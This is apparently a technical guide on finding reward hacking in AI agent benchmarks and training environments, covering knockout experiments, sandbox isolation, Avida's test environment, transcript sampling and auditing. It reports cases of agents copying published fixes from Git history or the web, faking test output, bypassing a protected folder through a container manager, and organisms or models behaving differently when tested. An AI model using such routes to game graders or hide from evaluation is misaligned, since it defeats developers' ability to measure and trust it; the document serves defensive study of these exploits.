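| GPT-5.4 | 59.9 | 56.6 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 58.6 | 57.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Opus 4.5 | 54.6 | 53.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0 | 54.5 | −0.5 | 0.2 |

The other seven models changed by less than 0.7 points. Scores on these tasks have a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so the difference between two independent scores has a margin of about 2.3. Only the first three falls are clearly larger than that, and they came from the three models that most often viewed the fix.

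The knockout changed the scores and also reversed the ranking of Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 appeared to be about three points better when the later history was available, but was about three points worse without it.

The last two columns need not match. An agent can learn the fix from a full log or a neighboring change without displaying the exact change, which makes the fall larger than the last column suggests. For GPT-5.4 the fall is smaller than that column suggests, perhaps because it could have solved some of those tasks without seeing the fix.

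*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) describes a similar leak in a set of tasks covering several programming languages. The software that built the environments had removed later history from Python projects but not from the others. After fixing this, the developers re-ran eight models on 300 tasks. None scored higher, and the largest falls were 8.0 points for Opus 4.7 and 5.0 for Kimi 2.6. The developers ran each model only once per condition, so the smaller changes could be noise. But if the fix had made no difference and each model's score had been equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of none rising would be about 1 in 256.

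An environment can be exploitable even if a knockout barely lowers the score. In another experiment in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, the researchers instructed four Qwen models to check the Git history before editing any file. Qwen3.5 27B had scored about 47% both with and without the later history, because it hardly used the exploit even when it was available. With the instruction and the history, it scored 55.5%.

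The experiment doesn't test the models with the instruction but without the later history. Checking older history might legitimately help them, so part of the improvement could come from the instruction itself.

### Closing the network

Designers can run the same comparison with network access. *GameLogicBench* (2026), a set of game-programming tasks, tested five combinations of model and agent software on tasks taken from public projects, with and without network access. Four of the five retrieved the original source code when they had access, and all four scored higher than they did without it. The researchers inspected a selection of these runs and found that the agents had reused the code directly.

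*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) audited 439 runs in which DeepSeek and Qwen models had network access, and found that the agent had fetched the published fix in 312 of them. Of the scored runs that fetched the fix, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network.

The 25-point difference does not reliably measure the effect of fetching the fix, because the agents decided for themselves whether to go online. If they did so mainly when a task was hard, the offline runs had easier tasks, and the true effect would be larger. In a knockout, the designer avoids this problem by running the same tasks with and without web access. The developers discarded all the scores from runs with web access, and enforced the ban by blocking the network instead of relying on the prompt.

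### Six isolation mechanisms

Knocking out routes one at a time is slow when an environment has many routes, so Zheng and colleagues estimated the effects without rerunning the agents. They had already collected 419 exploit episodes from 178 task packages and reconstructed how each one worked. For each of six common security measures, they asked which exploits it would have made impossible on its own. They counted a package as protected against a kind of exploit only if the measure would have stopped every episode of that kind in the package.

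The exploits were sorted by the safeguard that failed. In the four kinds that matter most here, the agent sees protected information, changes something the grader trusts, passes undeclared material to the grader, or controls the source of the score.

| Measure, used alone | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Run the grader in a separate environment | Removes 82–95% of exposed packages for each of the four kinds |
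| Hide the grader's files until grading | Achieves most of the separate grader's effect on protected information |
| Run the agent without administrator rights | Removes about half of the exposure for protected information and for tampering |
| Make the task files read-only | Removes about a third of the exposure to tampering |
| Restrict low-level system operations | Removes 2% |
| Block outgoing network traffic | Removes 2% |

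The figure for blocking the network is low because most of the exploits that Zheng and colleagues studied used files and processes inside the environment rather than the network. The audit that found 312 downloaded fixes covered a different collection of runs. The percentages describe only Zheng's collection, so a designer whose tasks come from public projects with published fixes should expect the network to matter far more.

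None of the six measures affected two further kinds of exploit. In one, the grader treats a crash or a malformed output as a success. In the other, a submission satisfies every formal check without doing what the designer intended. Isolation controls what an agent can reach, but these flaws are in how the grader interprets the result. For example, the agent that submitted an invalid proof received full reward even though its grader was separate.

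These estimates are untested, and they count the known routes that a measure would close. They assume that an agent whose route is closed would not find another, so they may overstate the number of exploits the measure would prevent.

### From a lower score to an exploit

A designer who wants to conclude from a knockout that an agent was exploiting something, here called X, has to establish several things:

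1. The score falls when the designer removes X, by more than it normally varies between runs.
2. The removal changed nothing else that affects the score.
3. Therefore, the score depended on X.
4. The agent used X in the runs that earned the extra score.
5. Using X in that way was not part of the intended task.
6. Therefore, the agent was exploiting X.

A fall in score after a knockout does not show what caused it until the designer has dealt with other explanations. The same limit applies to other comparisons. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) compared how well agents found the relevant files in benchmark tasks and in matched control tasks, to look for signs that the benchmark had leaked into their training. All the estimated differences were positive, but the main results were too imprecise to rule out zero. The paper's conclusion also warns that the comparison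 would not show that training data caused the difference.

An unchanged score after a knockout does not show that an agent is innocent, because *redundancy* in the environment may give the agent another route to the answer. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes two such routes in tasks about security flaws. With web access, one agent fetched the official fix within its first four tool calls after reading the bug description. In another task, an agent with the full Git history found the necessary change with a single search. Closing only one of these routes is not enough, and turning off an agent's web-search tool does not cut off its network access, because the agent can still download files from the command line.

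As with the toy genome, the remedy is to close all the known routes together, then reopen them one at a time. Suppose an agent solves 60% of tasks with both the web and the history available, 60% with either one alone, and 45% with neither. The 15-point drop appears only when both routes are closed, so closing just one would miss it.

*Switching to another route* is a related problem, but it arises because a language-model agent can change its plans during a run. An Avida organism with a null instruction runs what is left of its program, whereas an agent that finds the history missing may search the disk or try the network. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a family of models, describes agents that obtained published fixes by downloading a single file or a complete newer copy of the project, or by looking up the original bug discussion. One agent, given the task of repairing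 the testing tool pytest, installed a newer release of pytest and read the corrected code there.

Xiaomi removed later history, build leftovers and cached copies, and blocked network access. It then used a "hack agent" to search the cleaned environments for remaining exploits. The agent found many that the developers had not seen in training. They closed those and ran it again, finding more each round, until it could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment. That is much better evidence than a single knockout, but it shows only that one agent could find no more exploits. Xiaomi therefore kept auditing trajectories during training, because a model may discover new shortcuts as it changes. A designer should also audit trajectories after a knockout, since an agent that switches to another exploit can hide most of the effect of removing the first.

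*Side effects* of a knockout can lower an agent's score even if the agent never cheated. For example, blocking the network also prevents an agent from installing software it may legitimately need. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), which used agents to write specialized problem-solving programs, left the network open for this reason, but turned off the search tool and told the agents not to use the internet. It later found that no agent had tried to install anything, so complete isolation would not have hindered them. A designer can check for this kind of legitimate use before deciding what to remove.

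Other side effects are harder to foresee. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* reports that some runs took far longer than their commands required. Before each command, the agent software sent a request to a second model to check that the command was safe, but the researchers' server could not reach that model. Every request waited about 120 seconds before it failed and the command went ahead, so a run of 30 commands would take an extra hour. The researchers were not testing a knockout, but a designer who restricts network access for one could easily cause the same fault and mistake the delays for a weakness of the agent.

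Designers can run the official solution in the altered environment; if it no longer passes, the knockout has damaged the task. This check would miss a fault that only slows the agent down, so they should also run an agent known to work honestly and compare its running times in the original and altered environments.

*Unfamiliar conditions* can also make an agent do worse, which can be mistaken for the effect of losing a shortcut. For example, a model that has learned to read a project's recent history for background might waste time on a project that seems to have none. The best protection is to remove as little as possible. Xiaomi keeps the history up to the starting version and deletes only what came later, so the project still looks normal.

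Designers can also replace X with something similar but useless. Moreno and colleagues did this to study why duplicating part of a genome helps organisms evolve new functions. They tried inserting neutral filler, random instructions, or the duplicated instructions in scrambled order. Of these, only the scrambled copies gave a significant benefit over ordinary mutation, and exact copies did better still in a larger follow-up. The benefit therefore depended on the duplicated material, and partly on its order, rather than on the extra length. For a coding agent, the designer could substitute a later history of ordinary changes that doesn't contain the fix. If the score falls as much as it does when the whole history is deleted, the agent needed the fix and wasn't just confused by the missing history.

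*Honest use of X* is the hardest objection because further measurements cannot resolve it. In *SWE-Time* (2026), agents receive a report of something that stopped working and have to find the change that broke it. They may read the history up to a set date, compare old versions and run them. Removing that history would surely lower their scores, but the drop would show only that they had been doing the task properly. Even the agent that found its fix with one search of the Git history used a reasonable strategy. The bug description called the problem a regression of an earlier issue, and a human developer would probably have looked up that issue too.

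The designer therefore has to decide which uses are legitimate before running the knockout, and then separate them from the rest as far as possible. Git history can be split at the starting version, but the internet has no such clear dividing point. *DoGBench* acknowledges that internet access can help agents write documentation, but blocks it because the finished documents are public. If a score falls after such a block, the agents may have lost both answers to copy and sources for honest research. To separate the two effects, the designer has to look at what the agents found online and what they did with it.

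## Re-running suspects in isolation: Avida's analyse mode and its test environment

To see the effect of reversing a mutation or knocking out an instruction, a designer needs to run the altered organism by itself. Avida does this in a *test environment*, an isolated copy of the world that runs and measures one organism without affecting the population. Designers mostly use it after an experiment, through *analyse mode* (spelled "analyze" in the software), which re-runs and measures saved organisms. Ofria and Wilke explain that the option `-a` starts Avida in this mode, where it follows a script of commands instead of evolving a population.

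### A script, command by command

Suppose that a genotype with the ID number 52417 reproduces suspiciously fast. A designer could investigate it with the following script, in which the number and the names of the files are invented:

```
PURGE_BATCH
LOAD living.pop
LOAD ancestors.pop
FIND_LINEAGE 52417
RECALCULATE
DETAIL lineage.html id depth fitness length parent_dist html.sequence
FIND_GENOTYPE 52417
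TRACE
```

`PURGE_BATCH` empties the batch, which is the list of genotypes the script is working on. The two `LOAD` commands refill it with all the genotypes that were alive when Avida saved the population, and their ancestors. Avida writes the save files only if the designer includes the saves in the run's schedule, so the designer has to plan for them before there is anything to investigate.

`FIND_LINEAGE` keeps the chosen genotype and its ancestors and deletes everything else from the batch. If the script names no genotype, the command picks the one with the most living organisms. It can also pick the one with the highest fitness, but it searches the whole batch, so it may choose an ancestor that died out long ago. According to *cAnalyze.cc*, the source file for Avida's analyse mode, the command works backwards from each genotype to its parent and stops without warning when it can't find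 the next one. A designer who forgets to load the ancestors will get a very short lineage that looks complete, and should check that the first entry is the organism that started the experiment.

`RECALCULATE` runs each remaining genotype in the test environment and calculates its fitness, the time it takes to reproduce, and other measures, replacing any values loaded from the saved file. If the file includes the fitness recorded during the run, the designer can use `DETAIL` both before and after `RECALCULATE` to see whether the organism did as well in the population as it does alone.

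`DETAIL` prints a table with one row per genotype and whichever columns the designer asks for. Here they are the ID number, the position in the lineage, the fitness, the genome length, the number of differences from the parent, and the genome itself. Because the file name ends in `.html`, Avida colors each value according to whether it is higher or lower than the one above, and marks the mutations in the genome. Part of the table might look like this:

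| Depth | Fitness | Length | Differences from parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 0.52 | 60 | 1 |
| 141 | 0.52 | 60 | 1 |
| 142 | 8.31 | 60 | 1 |
| 143 | 8.33 | 60 | 1 |

In this invented example, a single mutation at depth 142 made the organism sixteen times as fit. A jump that large suggests that the organism gained a new reward rather than began copying itself more efficiently, but the table doesn't show how it earned the reward.

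`TRACE` runs a genotype in the test environment and writes a file that follows its execution line by line. An organism that computes its answer has to read its inputs, operate on them, and write out the result. If the trace shows an output written before any input is read, the organism is guessing. `TRACE` produces a separate file for every genotype in the batch, which could mean hundreds of files for a long lineage, so the script first uses `FIND_GENOTYPE` to keep only the suspect. The designer could also keep the organisms at depths 141 and 142, which differ by one instruction, and compare their traces.

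`TRUNCATE_LINEAGE` finds a lineage, runs each member in turn, and deletes everything after the first one that performs a chosen task. This automates the search for the step at which a behaviour arose, but only for tasks that the environment already defines, and an exploit is usually not one of them. `LOAD_SEQUENCE` loads a genome typed in as a string of letters, so a designer can undo one mutation by hand and run the edited genome next to the original. The script needs the same instruction set as the experiment, because the letters stand for different instructions if the set changes.

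A designer with many suspects can turn the procedure into one new command. *Analyze mode building your own commands* (2023), a page on Avida's wiki, gives an example command that takes a run's directory and writes out the run's main lineage.

### Which inputs the organism receives

By default, `RECALCULATE` and `TRACE` give every organism the same inputs each time, so results are repeatable and all organisms face the same problem. However, an organism can then score well by producing an answer that happens to be right for those inputs.

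The designer can instead ask for random inputs or supply particular ones. A related command, `RECALC`, can also repeat the test. For example, `RECALC use_random_inputs num_trials 20` runs each genotype 20 times on random inputs. A test like this would have helped to distinguish early organisms that computed their 16-bit answers from those that guessed correctly.

If a designer supplies the wrong number of inputs to `RECALCULATE` or `TRACE`, Avida ignores them and reports the problem only when the script has turned on detailed messages. Without those messages, the designer might believe that an organism had passed a test on new inputs when it had received only the usual ones. The script should therefore begin with `VERBOSE`, which turns the messages on.

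### Commands that map knockouts

Analyse mode can also run knockouts automatically. At each position in a genome, `MAP_MUTATIONS` replaces the instruction with each of the others in the set in turn, then knocks it out by substituting a null instruction. It runs each altered genome in the test environment and prints its fitness as a fraction of the original's. With 26 possible instructions, a genome 60 instructions long needs 1,560 tests, 1,500 for the replacements and 60 for the knockouts.

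Its table has a row for each position. The "Knockout" column is 1 if the organism did just as well without the instruction at that position, and 0 if it could no longer reproduce. Other columns give the fraction of substitutions there that were lethal, harmful, neutral or beneficial. The last numerical column, "Expected Entropy", is always zero because the programmers left that calculation unfinished.

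`MAP_MUTATIONS` reports only fitness. If a knockout halves an organism's fitness, the table does not show whether the organism lost a reward or copies itself more slowly. The table that Lenski and colleagues made for EQU had a separate column for each logic function, which is more useful for studying an exploit. The source code also lists the commands `MAP_TASKS` and `ANALYZE_KNOCKOUTS`. Judging by its name, `MAP_TASKS` is the one to try for a table like that.

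### What the test environment gets wrong

The test environment differs from conditions in the population in several ways, and a designer who doesn't know about them could easily mistake a problem with the test for a property of the organism.

One difference is the time limit. Avida runs an organism until it produces offspring, but some organisms never do, and no general method can determine whether any given program will eventually finish (the halting problem). Avida therefore stops after a set time and assumes that the organism is dead. According to Avida's *Settings for genealogy info in the test cpu* (2014), the limit is the length of the genome multiplied by a number that the designer can change. With a value of 20, an organism with 60 instructions has time to execute 1,200. Most organisms need only about five executions per instruction, or 300 in this case, but an organism that needed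 1,500 would count as dead in the test even if it was reproducing steadily in the population. Ofria and Wilke suggest using the population's own age limit where there is one, since an organism that needed longer than that would die in the population before reproducing.

Organisms whose offspring differ from them are also hard to test. If A produces B, the test must also run B to determine whether the line can continue. If B then produces A, the cycle can continue indefinitely, so A counts as viable. By default the test follows only three generations of offspring, so it would miss a longer cycle. Such cases are very rare. Ofria and Wilke write that they never occur when "implicit mutations" are on, but in a later edition of the chapter, Ofria, Bryson and Wilke write that they never occur when these are off. The later version makes more sense, because implicit mutations are changes that an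 organism's own program makes while copying itself, without any random error.

The test environment also reproduces limited resources poorly. In some experiments, the reward for an operation shrinks as more organisms perform it. An organism's fitness then depends on what the rest of the population was doing at the time, and a test that assumes different resource levels can make the organism look much fitter or less fit than it was. If someone kept a record of past resource levels, Avida's `LOAD_RESOURCES` command can now partly fix this by reading the record so that later commands can use the levels from a particular moment.

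Finally, the test environment runs each organism alone. In Tierra, an older system by Thomas Ray, some organisms evolved to lack essential parts of their genome and used their neighbors' copies instead. Such a parasite cannot reproduce by itself, so an isolated test would classify it as dead. A designer might then remove it from the list of suspects, even though it gains from others' work.

Ofria and Wilke say that test environments work remarkably well in most circumstances, and for ordinary organisms that seems right. For suspicious ones, it is worth checking the test against the population. The Avida settings page describes a cheap way to do this. For some statistics, Avida skips the test and assumes that a genotype is alive if enough organisms have had it. A designer can look for genotypes on which the two methods disagree, by loading the living genotypes and running these commands:

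```
RECALCULATE
FILTER viable == 0
FILTER num_cpus > 100
DETAIL suspects.dat id num_cpus fitness
```

The two `FILTER` commands keep only genotypes that fail to reproduce in the test but have more than a hundred living organisms. A genotype that common is very unlikely to be sterile. It may be slow or a parasite, or it may depend on a resource that the test lacks. It may also behave differently when it receives the test's inputs, as Charles Ofria's organisms did.

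### Ofria's experiment

Lehman and colleagues report that Ofria was studying how organisms adapt to high mutation rates. They can do this partly by becoming more robust, so that fewer mutations harm them. But organisms in Avida also evolve to perform tasks, which makes them run and reproduce faster. Ofria wanted to study robustness without that effect, so he tried to stop replication rates from improving at all.

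He set up the system to pause whenever a mutation occurred and did the following:

1. Run the mutant in an isolated test environment and measure how fast it reproduces.
2. Compare this with its parent's rate.
3. If the mutant is faster, eliminate it. Otherwise, leave it in the population.

At first the replication rates stayed constant, as Ofria expected, but then they began to rise. He discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognize them and stop reproducing. They appeared dead in the test, so the system kept them. In the population, where the inputs were different, they reproduced faster than their ancestors.

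Lehman and colleagues compare this to an animal playing dead in front of a predator. The comparison is apt, though no organism had to know anything about the test. A program could play dead by stopping when an input had a certain value. The system removed mutants that were fast in both the test environment and the population, and kept those that were fast only in the population, so over time it bred organisms that behaved differently in the two environments.

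This may also explain the delay before the rates rose. Suppose a mutation makes an organism stop reproducing on the test inputs but changes nothing else. The mutant passes the test because it doesn't reproduce there, so it is not faster than its parent. The mutation also does little harm in the population, where those inputs hardly ever occur. The mutant's descendants score zero in the test whatever other mutations they have, so every later improvement passes too. The lineage would need one such mutation before its speed could increase.

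The rule removed mutants that did too well in the test but left those that did badly, which nobody had reason to worry about. Ofria could have eliminated every mutant that failed to reproduce in the test. The experiment would have lost little, because mutants that really could not reproduce would leave no descendants anyway. But the organisms could then have evolved to reproduce slowly in the test instead of not at all, and he could not have removed all the slow mutants without removing the harmful mutations he wanted to study.

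Ofria gave the test environment random inputs with the same distribution as those in the population, so that an organism could no longer tell from its inputs whether it was being tested. This helped, but replication rates continued to improve. The organisms now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. For example, an organism could perform a task only when the last bit of an input was 1, which is true of about half of all random inputs. It then had a 50% chance of not performing the task during the test and so surviving. In the population, it would perform the task about half the time and reproduce faster as a result.

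Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage as the experiment ran, and eliminating any organism that would otherwise have reproduced faster than its ancestors. Because this measured organisms in the population itself, there was no separate test for them to detect. The tracking could also catch an organism that performed a task only occasionally, since it would still gain speed when it did.

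The same solution doesn't work for every exploit. Ofria wanted to prevent an increase in speed, which Avida can measure directly while organisms live in the population. Tracking speed would not have exposed the organisms that guessed 16-bit answers, because guessing and computing earned the same reward.

Ordinary use of analyse mode is less likely to run into this problem. The designer tests the organisms after evolution has finished, so the results don't affect which ones survive, and selection can't favour organisms that behave differently in the test. In Ofria's experiment, the test decided which mutants lived, so the organisms adapted to its inputs as part of their environment. This difference presumably explains why fixed inputs could remain the default in analyse mode without causing constant trouble.

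### How many tests are enough

The organisms that performed tasks at random show why a single test is weak evidence. Suppose that an organism shows a behaviour with probability *q* each time it runs. It passes one test without showing it with probability 1 − *q*, and passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of the tests catches the behaviour is therefore

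1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

| How often it shows the behaviour | 1 test | 5 tests | 10 tests | 100 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 96.9% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 5 |
| 10% | 10% | 41.0% | 65.1% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 2,995 |

For rare behaviours, the last column is close to 3 divided by *q*. By the same rule, if a designer runs 300 tests and never sees the behaviour, it could still occur in about 1% of runs.

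Ten tests would catch almost any organism that performs a task half of the time. But if a population produced 10,000 such mutants, about ten would pass all ten tests by luck. Ofria's system ran the test only when a mutation occurred, so identical offspring would not have faced it again, and one lucky mutant could have founded a large, fast-replicating family. More tests would also have favored organisms that perform the task less often. An organism that performs it in 10% of its runs still has a 35% chance of passing ten tests. Repeating the test would therefore have reduced the problem in Ofria's experiment but might not have ended it.

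Repeating a test is more effective when a designer examines one saved organism, because nothing new can evolve between runs. This mainly takes computing time, and an Avida organism needs very little.

### When the subject recognizes the test

The formula assumes that the tests are independent and that *q* is the same in the test as everywhere else. Ofria's first group of organisms violated the second assumption. They reproduced quickly in the population but never on the test inputs, so *q* in the test was zero. Since 1 − (1 − 0)ⁿ is zero for every *n*, repeating the test would not have revealed them.

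An isolated test is informative only if the organism behaves there as it does elsewhere. A designer can't tell this from the test results alone, because an organism that recognizes the test and changes its behavior may produce the same results as one that doesn't. The designer also needs information from outside the test, such as the fitness recorded during the run, the number of living organisms with that genotype, or the rate at which a lineage is spreading.

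When the population and test results differ, the organism may still not be exploiting anything, since the test environment also fails to reproduce the population's resources and neighbors. The designer can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time. If an organism reproduces in the population but not in the test, the obvious first step is to change only the test inputs, using some that organisms received in the population. If it now reproduces, it was reacting to the inputs. The designer can then run `TRACE` with both sets of inputs and look for the point where the program takes a different path. Knockouts would be harder to use here because `MAP_MUTATIONS` has no option to change the inputs. It also divides each result by the original organism's fitness, so the figures are meaningless if that organism scores zero in the test.

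A language model has many more clues for recognizing a test than an Avida organism does, because it can read the wording of a task and inspect the files around it. A model that used them to recognize a test could behave differently there, and repeating the same test would not reveal the difference.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't by itself invalidate the test. Ofria's organisms stopped reproducing when they received the test inputs, but a model may mention that it could be in a test and then act as it would have anyway. It may also be nearly as suspicious during ordinary work, in which case its suspicion does little to distinguish tests from real use. A developer could check both by giving the model the same tasks with and without the details that seem to make it suspicious, and comparing what it does.

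## Reading transcripts and checking them against what happened

An isolated re-run shows what an agent does in a test, which may differ from what it did when it earned its score. For a language-model agent, the designer usually also has a transcript of the original run. Reading it afterwards cannot affect the agent's behaviour in that run, and often reveals an exploit in plain words. But a transcript covers only part of what happened, so a careful reviewer also checks it against other records.

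### What a transcript contains

A transcript contains both the model's own writing and the output that the surrounding software adds after each tool call. A reviewer has to tell them apart, because a model can write text that looks like tool output. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, an agent wrote out passing results for six tests it had never run.

The model's reasoning can make an ambiguous action easier to interpret. Xiaomi's October 2026 report on MiMo-V2.6 gives several examples from software-repair tasks. In one, the agent had to correct a mistake in the pages that Sphinx, a documentation tool, generates. It wrote, "The issue is likely fixed in later versions", and then listed the published versions of Sphinx. Developers list versions for many ordinary reasons, so the command alone would prove little, but the agent's comment shows that it was looking for a finished fix. A list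 of version numbers contains no fix, and Xiaomi classes this step as a precursor to copying, so the reviewer has to read on to find out whether the agent downloaded one of those versions.

### Choosing which runs to read

A single training step of MiMo-V2.6 produces 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, or about 25,000 attempts in total. The attempts average more than 100,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). Nobody can read them all, so the designer has to choose a sample.

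The formula for repeated tests, 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, also gives the chance that *n* randomly chosen transcripts include at least one exploit, where *q* is now the share of runs that contain one. With exploits in 1% of runs, the chance for 300 transcripts is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95, or 95%.

This is the chance that the sample contains an exploit, which the reviewer may still miss. A reviewer who recognizes 80% of exploits has a 91% chance of finding at least one in the 300 transcripts, and one who recognizes 35% has a 65% chance. The sample also gives only a rough idea of how common the exploit is. Samples of this size will contain three cases on average, but about one in five will contain one case or none.

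The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but attempts at the same task often aren't. Suppose 1% of tasks have a flaw that every attempt exploits. A designer who reads one transcript from each of 300 tasks still has a 95% chance of seeing the exploit. If the designer instead reads four transcripts from each of 75 tasks, which is also 300 transcripts, the chance drops to 53%.

Instead of sampling at random, a designer can read only runs that earned a high reward. If exploits earn high rewards more often than other runs do, they make up a larger share of this group. The share is

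*q* × *s* ÷ *h*,

where *s* is the fraction of exploit runs that earn a high reward and *h* is the fraction of all runs that do. In the following example, with invented numbers, 100 of 10,000 runs contain an exploit, and 90 of those 100 earn full reward.

| Which runs the designer reads | Runs in the group | Runs with an exploit | Share | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
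| Any run | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | about 300 |
| Full reward, on hard tasks (20% of runs earn it) | 2,000 | 90 | 4.5% | about 66 |
| Full reward, on easy tasks (90% of runs earn it) | 9,000 | 90 | 1% | about 300 |

So high-reward sampling saves a lot of reading on tasks where honest work usually fails, but none on tasks where it usually succeeds. It also overstates how common exploits are, since 4.5% of the high-reward runs on the hard tasks contain one but only 1% of all runs do. It leaves out the ten runs in which the agent tried an exploit and failed, which may reveal a flaw that a later agent could use. A sensible designer would read random runs to estimate how common exploits are and high-reward runs to find examples quickly.

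### Reading four attempts together

Xiaomi's auditors work on groups of attempts. Before using a coding task in training, the developers have an agent attempt it four times. An auditing agent, which is also a language model, then receives all four attempts in one workspace, along with the problem statement, the tests and the official fix. For each attempt it can read the submitted code, the test output and the full conversation log. It works in this order:

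1. Write down what a correct solution has to do.
2. Check whether the tests cover those requirements.
3. Judge each submitted solution against the requirements.
4. Compare that judgment with the reward the attempt received.

The last step has four possible results:

| | Auditor judges the solution correct | Auditor judges it incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests passed** | Agreement | The tests may be incomplete, or the agent may have exploited them |
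| **Tests failed** | The tests may be too strict, or something may have broken during the run | Agreement |

The auditor judges the solution before looking at its reward, which should keep the reward from influencing the judgment, but the separation is imperfect because the test output is in the same workspace. Xiaomi treats a disagreement between the judgment and the reward as a reason to review the task, not as proof that the tests are wrong. It also runs the tests eight times with and without the official fix, because a test that passes only sometimes could cause a disagreement.

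An auditor who reads several attempts together can notice one that differs from the rest. If three attempts spend hours narrowing down a bug and the fourth goes straight to the right line, the fourth deserves a closer look. The comparison is less useful when all four take the same shortcut, because none of them stands out.

This procedure can miss a copied answer, because the copy can be correct. In the telecom task that Zheng and colleagues describe, one agent matched the records itself and another downloaded the hidden answers. An auditor who judged only the submitted files would put both runs in the "agreement" cell at the top left, because the second agent's file had the right name, format and content and passed all ten of the grader's tests. The file doesn't record how the agent produced it, so the auditor has to find the download in the transcript and recognize that the downloaded file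 was an answer key. Xiaomi therefore also uses the conversation logs to check how each agent got its reward.

Some findings from such reviews are hard to classify. In separate audits, Xiaomi reviewed submitted code as a maintainer would. Models trained on test results without a comparison of attempts increasingly wrote code that suppressed errors, relaxed input checks, or changed settings only for the evaluation. Changing settings for the evaluation looks like an exploit, but suppressing errors may just be bad programming that happens to pass more tests.

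### Following a suspect action to the score

A suspicious command in a transcript can explain the score only if the command worked, its effect lasted until the agent submitted its answer, and the grader used the result. After checking these conditions, the designer can use a knockout to test whether the score depended on the command.

Zheng and colleagues recorded which evidence their annotators relied on, and explain what each kind can establish:

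| Record | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Transcript | What did the agent attempt? |
| Task configuration and the files used to build the environment | Was the exploit available? |
| The grader's source code | Would the grader have responded to such an attempt? |
| The grader's output and the reward record | Did the attempt affect the reward? |

One of their cases shows why the answer to the last question should be recorded separately. An agent had to plan city districts for the game *Civilization VI* and save its answer in a folder it had no permission to change. It found that the program managing its container accepted commands from inside the container without a password. The agent used that program to place its answer in the protected folder, then read the file back to confirm it was there. The grader rejected the file and the run earned no reward, even though the attack looked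 successful in the transcript.

Sampling high-reward runs would have missed this one, although it revealed a serious flaw. The exposed program was part of the evaluation software, not the task, so every benchmark using the same setup had the same weakness. Benchmark designers could not have found it by checking their own files.

Failed attempts of this kind seem to be common. For 43% of the exploits, the annotators could not match the enabling condition to any category on their list. In about half of these, the agent had relied on a feature of its workspace that the grader ignored. The annotators could settle these cases only because somebody had kept the grader's output and the reward records.

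A reviewer short of time who reads only the opening of a transcript, where the agent makes its plan, and the end, where it submits its answer, would miss many exploits. In Zheng and colleagues' collection, the agents usually did legitimate work first. The median exploit attempt began 60% of the way through the run, and the median first success came at 76%.

### Searching before training and auditing during it

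A review may find an exploit in a training run only after the model has learned it, so Xiaomi had its "hack agent" search the environments before training. The developers gave the agent examples from their early experiments, such as fixes that agents had recovered from cached files. The hack agent checked for these known exploits first and then looked for new ones.

Designers can also find exploits early with a trial training run. The designer tells the model that the purpose is to find flaws in the task. Whenever the model sees an unintended way to earn reward, it should write a fixed marker such as "CHEAT:", explain the exploit, and then use it. Training still reinforces exploits, but most of them are now labeled. The designer searches the transcripts for the marker, checks whether each reported exploit is real, and repairs the environment. When further training produces no new reports,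 the designer discards the trial model and trains a new one with the normal prompt.

The designer can also give the model a small reward for each real exploit it reports and a small penalty for each false report. This should encourage useful reports, but somebody has to check them, which is hard when there is no clear right answer.

The marker lets the designer find every announced exploit with a text search instead of reading a sample of transcripts. But the model can announce only what it reasons about. An agent that plans to overwrite a test file has to think about the file and can easily mention it, whereas a chatbot that earns higher ratings by flattering people may do so without any explicit plan. A habit that the model had before the trial is even less likely to appear in its reports, because it doesn't have to be learned in training. The method has worked in at least one environment,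 but there is little evidence on how many exploits it misses, so a lack of reports doesn't show that the environment is sound.

Besides its audits during the real training run, Xiaomi had a grading agent compare the attempts at many of the coding tasks. When the agent confirmed that an attempt had relied on a leaked or outside answer, it set that attempt's reward to zero before the software calculated the advantages. In the earlier example of eight attempts at a hard bug, the copied fix would then score zero like the rest, so the model would learn nothing from the group instead of learning to copy.

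With this correction, confirmed reward hacking stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training for both the larger and the smaller model. That is a good result for a run of this size, though 2% of the 25,000 attempts in each training step would still be about 500. The true share could be higher, because the grading agent needed evidence before it changed a reward, and its rule covered only copied answers.

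### A collection of labeled transcripts

Measuring how well a reviewer does requires transcripts for which the right answer is already known. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published such a collection, called MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), with 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks.

METR found the reward-hacking runs among its existing evaluations by investigating anomalous scores, searching for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "fast path", and having language models classify transcripts. People reviewed each run before it went into the collection, which contains 103 runs in which a model tried to get around the limits of its task without being told to. In one, the model was supposed to make a training script run faster, but it skipped the training and presented a link to the original model as the finished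 product. In another, the rules prohibited training on answers written by hand, but the model wrote sample answers and used them anyway.

Most of the other labeled runs come from experiments in which METR instructed a model to do badly on purpose. The collection also has 1,014 runs that reviewers confirmed as harmless, and 8,229 that METR presumes harmless but has not fully checked. METR expects about 6% of these presumed labels to be wrong, or nearly 500 runs. That is several times the number of natural examples in the collection, so it makes sense that METR tests its monitors only on the reviewed runs.

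METR warns that the number of labeled runs is a poor measure of how often models cheat. The search was more likely to find cheating on tasks where an exploit produces a strange score, and by models that describe what they are doing in recognizable words. An exploit with an ordinary score and an innocent description would probably have ended up among the 8,229.

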